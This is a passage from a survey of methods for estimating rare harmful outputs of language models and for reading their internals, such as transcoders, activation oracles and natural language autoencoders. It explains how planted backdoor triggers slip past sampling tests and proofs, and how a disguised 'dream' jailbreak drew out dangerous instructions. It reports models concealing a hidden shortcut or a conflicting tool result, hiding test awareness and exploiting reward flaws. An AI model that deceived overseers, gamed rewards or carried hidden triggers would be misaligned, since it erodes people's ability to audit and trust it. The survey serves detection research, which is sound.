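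To measure such probabilities with fewer samples, they use importance sampling. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful answers, sample from the copy, and correct for how much more likely the steering made each answer:

estimate = average of h(y) · p(y)/q(y)

Here y is an answer from the copy, h(y) is 1 if a judge model labels it harmful and 0 otherwise, p(y) is the original model's probability for that answer, and q(y) is the copy's. Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers from the copy are harmful, and the copy was 5,000 times as likely as the original to write each of them. Each harmful answer counts as 0.0002, and the estimate is 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 answers from the original model would probably have contained no harmful ones.

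If the steering is too strong, the steered copy writes harmful answers that the original model almost never would, and misses harmful answers that the original might write. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the two models' predictions or switch to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings that should make the estimates least noisy.

Their estimates generally agreed with plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But this comparison left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples had produced nothing harmful, where the method would be most useful. An estimate of zero can also be misleading. For one offensive request, the estimate for Qwen2.5 7B was exactly zero, but for a rewording with the same meaning it was 14 per cent.

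Such differences were common. When Llama was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in 8 million, but for the riskiest of 25 rewordings it was 28 per cent. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the chance of a harmful answer when someone words the same request differently.

Angell and colleagues also used extreme value theory to forecast the riskiest prompts in a set of 7,725 reworded requests. Their estimates for 30 per cent of the requests gave reliable forecasts for the other 70 per cent. However, this was much easier than forecasting a deployment, because they split the set at random and the second part was only slightly more than twice the size of the first.

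### Rare inputs in small networks

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the related problem of estimating how often a random input leads a model to produce a particular output, given a formal description of how inputs are generated. The model always chooses its most likely next token, so all the randomness comes from the input.

Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random sequences from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or pieces of Python code, with each token sampled independently. The rare behaviour was outputting a particular target token. They ran billions of random inputs to find target tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then tested whether their methods could estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the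 model.

Two of the methods apply importance sampling to the inputs. One uses gradients to make tokens that favour the target behaviour more common at each position. The other changes an input one token at a time, so it can also find combinations of tokens that work together. Both have to find at least one input that produces the behaviour, just as a prompt search does.

The alternative, activation extrapolation, needs no such input. The team's main version records the activation vector just before the final logits for each of n inputs and splits it into a part along a direction chosen for its effect on the target and a remainder. If the two vary independently, the first part from any input can be combined with the remainder from any input, which gives n² combinations.

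For example, suppose the model chooses the target only when both parts of the input have unusual values, each of which occurs on one input in 10,000. Among 65,536 inputs, about 6.6 will have the right first part and 6.6 the right second part, but probably none will have both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives about 43 successes among 4.3 billion combinations, or one in 100 million. This is correct if the parts are independent. If the unusual values tend to occur together, the true probability could be as high as one in 10,000.

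Importance sampling performed best. The version that treats each position separately did better on the smaller models, and the version that finds combinations did better on the larger ones. Activation extrapolation was second best, and a method that fitted a bell curve to the gap between logits barely beat a constant guess.

This ranking depends on the scoring. Wu and Hilton's loss for an estimate q of a true probability p is

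p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would make the loss infinite, so the researchers adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which were known in this test but would not be for a real rare behaviour.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the test on the same models with a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Activation extrapolation avoided this but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens.

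They also tried a method that reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. An event with a probability of one in 100 million could be split into eight steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the one before. At each step, the method keeps the activation vectors that come closest to producing the target, copies them, and varies the copies. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method did better than activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, activation extrapolation did better because it tends to overestimate, so someone who mainly fears missing a catastrophe might prefer it.

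Unlike importance sampling on text, the step-by-step method can produce activation vectors that no actual text would cause, and these still count towards the estimate. Parulekar and Liu therefore describe its results as diagnostic evidence rather than guarantees.

### Estimates from a network's structure

An output's probability is sometimes easy to estimate even when finding an input that produces it is practically impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen string, but because the function behaves as if random, each string has a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. Importance sampling would estimate the probability as zero because it would not find such an input.

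The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, has since tried to calculate a network's outputs from its structure. *Competing with sampling*, the center's account of its work in 2025, gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each condition holds on one input in a million, and the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. One can estimate it from about 3 million samples, a million for each condition, whereas finding a single catastrophe by chance would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

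The Center's general conjecture is the matching sampling principle. It holds that every network has an explanation, not much longer than its list of weights, from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling can with the same computation. With k random inputs, sampling has

expected squared error = variance of the output / k

If a network outputs 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance is 0.25, and estimating its average output from 10,000 samples gives a typical error of 0.005. The algorithm has to be at least as accurate in the time those 10,000 runs would take. It must also work for many randomly chosen questions about the network, because otherwise the explanation could just contain the answer.

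The algorithm has to deduce its estimate from the structure. If it runs 100 inputs and the output is always 1, it can count those 100 but can't assume that other inputs will give the same output unless the explanation supplies a reason. Unlike the labelled circuits that people read, these explanations could be as large as the network and just as hard to understand.

A single neuron illustrates part of the idea. Suppose it adds two independent inputs, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The sum has mean 0 and variance 2, so we can calculate without sampling that the chance it exceeds 8 is about 8 in a billion. In a deep network the distributions are no longer exact bell curves, so the Center also tracks higher-order statistics, called cumulants, which describe features such as lopsidedness and how several neurons vary together.

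In 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported that this approach was more accurate than sampling for wide MLPs with random weights. The Center also demonstrated it on rare outputs. But a network with random weights hasn't learned anything. The method ignores most of the higher-order statistics, and training can make some of them large. The Center reported progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer where only the final weights are trained, which is still far from a language model. It expects trained networks to be much harder, and acknowledges that the method has to handle them to be useful in practice.

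### Proofs from explanations

Unlike an estimate, which can be wrong without anyone noticing, a proof gives a guaranteed limit. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the compact proofs method, in which a program called a verifier takes a network's weights and an explanation of how the network works. The verifier returns a guaranteed lower bound on the network's accuracy on a specified set of inputs. A good proof is compact, meaning it takes little computation, and its bound is tight, meaning close to the true accuracy.

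Gross and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using one-layer transformers without MLPs that find the largest number in a list. The simplest proof runs the model on every possible list. There are about 17 million lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and more than 10¹⁸ lists of ten.

An explanation allows a shorter proof. Suppose the explanation is that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. The verifier could check for each pair of numbers that the larger one gets more attention, which takes only a few thousand comparisons. It would then check that the model copies each number correctly, and calculate the most that the other numbers in the list could interfere.

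Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs. They also found that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound, so the bound can serve as a test of the explanation. But they couldn't do much to shorten the part of the proof about what the attention heads copy, and they didn't learn anything fundamentally new about the model from the proofs.

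The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger models is a problem called compounding structureless errors. An explanation never accounts for every detail of the weights, and a proof has to assume that the unexplained parts do as much damage as possible. Suppose a logit gap has 100 unexplained contributions, each of which can raise or lower it by 0.1. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 1. The proof has to allow for the worst case, which is 10. If the right answer leads by 3, the model will almost always be correct, but the proof can't guarantee it.

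With 10,000 such contributions, the typical total grows to 10 and the worst case to 1,000. In a deeper network, the possible error from one layer also feeds into the next. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst case with a typical case, which would give tighter results, but those results would no longer be proven. The Alignment Research Center similarly gives up proof to get tighter estimates.

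### What happens if there is a planted trigger

Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave whenever it sees a certain five-token string, and parts of the string alone have no effect. The forecasts by Jones and colleagues assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Even if that holds and one prompt in a million contains the trigger, a test of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it, and the ten highest scores would give no sign of it. In the worked example, the forecast for the riskiest of a million prompts would still be 5.4 per cent, although the million would probably include one that always makes the model misbehave. An attacker who knows the trigger would also use it much more often than once in a million prompts.

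Angell and colleagues' estimates apply to the prompts they sample from, and their forecasts rely on later prompts being similar. If those prompts don't contain the trigger, the model may respond to them safely, and the estimates could be correct without revealing the trigger.

A model might behave well until it detects that it is no longer in training. For this case, Wu and Hilton suggest choosing an input distribution wide enough to include anything the model might receive. Catastrophe would need a strict definition, because otherwise random inputs could produce one by accident. But in such a wide distribution, a given five-token trigger might have a probability of only 10⁻²⁵ at any one position, so importance sampling would fail for the same reason as a prompt search. Activation extrapolation would use samples without the trigger, so it would miss any unusual activations that the trigger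 causes.

A calculation from the weights could in principle account for the trigger without finding it, because the weights must contain something that responds to it, but the explanation would have to include that part of the network. In the example with three conditions, suppose the trigger appears in one input in a million and is the only thing that makes any of the conditions true. Each condition would still have a probability of one in a million, but all three would always occur together. The true probability of a catastrophe would be 10⁻⁶, while an algorithm that treated the conditions as independent would estimate 10⁻¹⁸, which is too low by a factor of a trillion.

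A planted trigger can't make a correct proof false, as long as the specified inputs include the trigger. But the trigger can be among the inputs on which the proof allows failures. A guaranteed accuracy of 95 per cent allows failures on one input in 20. To rule out a trigger with a probability of 10⁻²⁵, the proof would have to limit failures to less than 10⁻²⁵ of inputs.

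## What makes circuit explanations hard to scale to large models?

Researchers could rule out a planted trigger by examining a model's structure only if they could explain nearly everything the model does, and published circuits cover far less than that. Even the model's response to a single prompt is often hard to explain. Lindsey and colleagues' graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Several obstacles to explaining circuits get worse as models grow and write longer answers.

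### The cost and errors of a replacement model

The graphs for Haiku depend on a cross-layer transcoder, which researchers have to train first. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the training time for two small Google models. A transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU. One with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours, or 18 times as long. Part of the increase comes from assuming more features and three times as much training text, but a larger model probably represents more concepts, so it should need more features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features and learned from about 16 billion tokens.

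Even a large transcoder leaves part of the computation unexplained. In one representative graph, made with 10 million features, error nodes supplied about 20 per cent of the input to the most important nodes. On a stricter measure, which counts only influence that goes from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node, the graph explained 61 per cent.

The team also made the same changes to activations in the original model and in the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers. Larger transcoders did not fix this. A graph can therefore be roughly right about each step and still predict poorly how a change in an early layer will affect the output.

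A transcoder's errors can be worst on the inputs that matter most for safety. In one test, a model refused a request for a macro that searches for passwords, even though the spelling and capitalization had been scrambled to disguise it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. They think the transcoder did badly because the prompt was so unlike ordinary text. Many triggers and jailbreaks are also unlike ordinary text.

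Features also become narrower as a transcoder grows, which leaves more of them for someone to group together afterwards. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them, because each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the word occurs. Tracing plain neurons, as Arora and colleagues did, avoids the transcoder and its errors, but their method also holds attention fixed.

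### What frozen attention hides

Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a language model continues with "Sally" because an attention head attends to the word that came after the earlier "Aunt". Haiku's graph for this prompt shows edges from "Sally" features to "say Sally" features but nothing about the earlier "Aunt", so a reader learns only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the text.

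The same gap appears when Haiku has to choose among three options for the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature on the tokens after that option, but it doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases where missing attention made their graphs "essentially useless".

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added attention to the graphs. Where Franco and colleagues' method splits a head's attention score into channels, this one splits it into pairs of features, leaving aside normalisation and errors:

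score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ · gⱼ · wᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ is the activation of feature i at the current token, gⱼ is the activation of feature j at the earlier token, and wᵢⱼ measures how well the two features match according to the head's weights. In the Aunt Sally example, a large term might pair "this word is Aunt" with "the previous word was Aunt". If their activations were 2 and 3 and wᵢⱼ was 0.5, this pair would add 3 to the score.

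The main difficulty is the number of feature pairs. With about 100 active features at each token, an attention head's comparison of two tokens involves up to 10,000 terms, one for each pair. Several heads may also jointly produce a behaviour, in which case the terms for any one of them could be misleading.

Explaining attention remains an open problem. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) starts from the premise that researchers still lack tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token. Its method looks for a few directions along which the query vector of the attending token matches the key vector of the attended token. It then calculates how much of the attention score these directions explain and how much they leave unexplained.

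### Graphs that outgrow their readers

Pruning makes a graph readable by discarding some of the explanation. The table shows four versions of the graph for one acronym prompt. The second column gives the share of important nodes' input that comes from nodes still in the graph.

| Nodes kept | Input explained |
|---|---|
| 236 | 87% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 55 (default setting) | 70% |
| 27 | 58% |

All four versions explain a single step of a short answer. Current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and each token has its own graph, so a full account of a 10,000-token response would need 10,000 graphs. The later graphs would also be much larger, because a 10,000-token context has about a thousand times as many active features as a 10-token prompt, and about a million times as many possible connections between features. Automatic labelling saves reading time, but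 it doesn't identify which of the 10,000 steps to trace.

The most capable model with a published attribution graph by late 2026 was probably Claude Opus 4.6, whose size Anthropic has not disclosed. The graph appears in a paper about a different method, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They gave Opus a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The graph, built from sparse autoencoder features, showed that Opus worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question. Opus later attended to that answer more strongly than to the tool's result.

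This is one graph of one chosen case, and the paper doesn't report the resources needed to produce it. *ADAG*, which needs no transcoder, repeats its analyses on Qwen3 32B, a model with public weights and four times as many parameters as the Llama model in its main experiments.

### Replacing a layer with its descriptions

A circuit can be too large to read and still have accurate labels. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested whether descriptions of features are accurate enough to do the features' job. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) describes the experiment, which used Pythia 160M. The team first trained a transcoder to imitate the MLP in the sixth layer:

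f(x) = W₂ · TopK(W₁x + b₁) + Wₛx + b₂

TopK keeps the 32 most active features at each token and sets the rest to zero. The term Wₛx is a direct linear route from input to output, which improves the imitation without making the features harder to interpret.

The team then described each feature automatically and replaced the features' true activations with a simulator's predictions. They passed these predictions through the rest of the transcoder and measured how well Pythia could still predict text.

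*Can We Partially Rewrite Transformers in Natural Language?*, EleutherAI's summary of the work, reports that the increase in loss was statistically similar to the increase from replacing the transcoder's sparse output with zeros, which is equivalent to having no features. A second version, which used a sparse autoencoder instead of the transcoder, gave similar results.

Feature descriptions that seem good one at a time could still fail together. Suppose a transcoder has 30,000 features, 32 of which are active at a given token. A simulator that correctly activates all 32 but wrongly activates 1 per cent of the others would add about 300 false features, roughly nine for every real one. The usual scores can be misleading here because they are computed for each description on a sample with far more active examples than ordinary text would contain.

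EleutherAI concludes that descriptions need much more detail. Part of the problem may also be the simulator, a language model that could misjudge activations even with a perfect description. The experiment covered one layer of a model with 160 million parameters. Rewriting a whole network this way would also let errors in each layer carry into the next.

### Asking a second model about the activations

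Some researchers now train a language model to take another model's activations as input and produce text about them, rather than trying to assemble explanations from parts. The three main versions of this idea differ in what the training rewards.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations. The oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of additional trained weights. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and at each placeholder the method adds an activation vector v to the oracle's own vector h:

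h(new) = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same length as h, so the oracle can read vectors from different layers. The oracle is trained to answer about a million questions. Some are about instructions that the model under study had received, such as what tone to take. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, and a third type requires the oracle to give up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. Training took 10 H100 hours for a model with 8 billion parameters, while the estimate for a transcoder on Gemma 2 9B is nearly 400 times as high.

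The team tested whether the oracles could uncover hidden information in models. In one test, other researchers had trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to hint at a secret word without writing it. The oracle identified the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, a Llama model followed hidden instructions in its prompt, and the oracle identified them 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent. Methods that used only prompts matched or beat the oracle on one of the three tests of this kind.

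*Activation Oracles* also addresses the possibility that an oracle might reconstruct the text that produced an activation and answer from that text, without learning anything about the model. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this by having one model reconstruct the text and another answer questions about it without seeing any activations, and found that at least some standard tests require no knowledge from inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models on invented people and gave the oracle activations from prompts that contained only a name. Oracles for open models gave the correct answer about 14 per cent of the time when asked for a detail such as the person's favourite food, compared with 5 per cent without training. Reconstructing the text can't explain that gain, but most of the answers were still wrong.

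### Passing the answer through a list of concepts

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) added a step that people can inspect. An encoder converts the activations at each token into 16 active concepts out of 32,768. A second model, the decoder, receives only these concepts and a question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many purposes.

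The Transluce team first trained both parts on passages of 48 tokens. The model under study reads the first 32, the encoder sees its activations on tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder has to predict the last 16 tokens. The loss is

L = −Σ log p(sₜ | earlier s, concepts)

where each s is one of those last 16 tokens. The team then trained the decoder to answer questions about what the model assumes about its user.

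The researchers tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In one test, they gave Llama the answer to a hard question about prime numbers as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked whether it had used a shortcut, Llama usually made up a clever calculation, while the decoder often revealed the hint. In another test, they used disguised requests to make Llama give dangerous instructions. When the requests presented the instructions as part of a dream, the decoder recognised the harmful action half the time, compared with less than 30 per cent for every other method. But for another disguise, passing on the full activations instead of the list of concepts more than tripled the success rate. The list makes answers easier to check, but it can leave out information that an auditor needs.

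Researchers can also use the list to partly check surprising answers. Llama usually cited the user's safety when it refused a harmful request, but the decoder attributed about half the refusals to legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, the description of one of the most active concepts mentioned legal contexts, but it also mentioned full stops and future events, so the agreement is weak evidence of why Llama refused. The evidence is better in a similar case, where the decoder linked Llama's error of treating 9.11 as larger than 9.9 to dates. Earlier researchers had corrected such errors by suppressing neurons related to dates.

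### Rebuilding the activation from words

The natural language autoencoder of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needs no questions. It consists of two language models. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a few paragraphs of text, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

The team reports the result as the share of variance explained, which is 0 if ĥ is no better than guessing the average activation and 1 if ĥ matches the activation exactly. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and ĥ gives 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

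This objective doesn't require readable text, and some early runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. The team therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text, and starts by training both models on the resulting summaries. This keeps the explanations readable, but they already sound like reports of a model's thoughts before the main training begins.

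Anthropic used the method while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as though the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the team to look for faulty training data, and they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the answers.

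The team also looked for signs that Opus recognised tests without mentioning it. They read explanations at 50 tokens of each response and counted the response if any explanation described the situation as an evaluation. They counted more than 5 per cent of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10, Opus never mentioned being tested. They also counted 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. The share of responses counted fell when the team made the tests more realistic, but it doesn't give the probability that the model believes it is in a test.

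The team tested the autoencoder on a model whose hidden objective was known, from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. An auditing agent with the autoencoder could discover that the model was exploiting known flaws in how its responses were rewarded, even without access to the training data. The result depended on the layer, because the output of autoencoders trained on a later layer never described those flaws as such. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agent. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) later compared models before and after fine-tuning, and recovered the secret word from most of the models that hint at one.

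These autoencoders also require a lot of compute. The main stage of training for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours. Each explanation is about 500 tokens, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token response would require generating 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for responses longer than about 10,000 tokens, so long reasoning is as much of a problem for these autoencoders as it is for circuits.

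### Plausible but false descriptions

A fluent explanation can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often guess incorrectly and rarely express doubt, because they were not trained to. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle they had trained about a request to bypass electronic locks, it made up an explanation about how memorable a brand name was. Rewording a question could change an oracle's scores by 10 per cent in either direction.

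Autoencoders also produce many false claims about the text a model has read, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one produced a claim that named a source the passage didn't mention. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. These findings cover only claims about the text, because nobody can directly check a claim about what the model believes.

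Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective is the problem, because a text can contain enough information to identify an activation while describing it wrongly. If a verbaliser wrote "cheese" whenever an activation was about the moon, the reconstructor could learn this and rebuild the activation perfectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. The wording therefore probably contains no secret code, but a consistent mistake like "cheese" would survive translation.

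Some evidence supports this distinction between identifying and describing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites work by Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. It reports that his explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but that simple linear classifiers were better at detecting properties of the same activations.

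*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes a more direct test, which is to judge each claim separately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted one claim at a time and found that removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were true. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims with several changes, including using multiple layers and token positions. They also found that long training can make autoencoders worse at some auditing tasks, so better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more useful explanation.

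### Complete explanations or useful tools?

These methods reflect a disagreement about what interpretability should aim for. Ameisen and colleagues describe the ultimate goal of circuit research as "globally interpretable units connected by interpretable edges which are globally valid". EleutherAI, in its summary, similarly describes a complete rewrite of a network in understandable form as the field's greatest ambition. The alternative is to judge a tool by whether it helps someone find a problem, even if nobody understands how the tool reaches its answers.

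The main argument for complete explanations is that they would help researchers predict how a model behaves on inputs nobody has tried. Researchers could also test each step and reuse it in later work. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that activation oracles give up these advantages. An autoencoder can suggest what a model represents at one point in its computation, but not the algorithm that uses it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model might be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for its own backdoor, in which case a circuit could reveal what an autoencoder misses.

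Researchers have completely explained little of any large model, which supporters of practical tools can cite in their favour. Anthropic's team traced the Russian answers to faulty training data without identifying a circuit for the behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, also complains that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves", because experts still have to interpret the output.

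Some of the new tools also look less promising when judged by their usefulness. Karvonen and colleagues found that simple prompts were good at detecting invented facts, so reading activations may add little for that task. In *AuditBench*, an agent that tried many varied prompts found more planted behaviours than one with an activation oracle.

The better choice depends on what someone wants to claim. An auditor looking for one serious fault can tolerate false leads if they are easy to check. In the rigged calculation case, the team formed a hypothesis from the autoencoder's explanations and then checked it with the attribution graph. But neither an activation reader nor a graph of a single prompt can support a claim that no input will trigger a behaviour.
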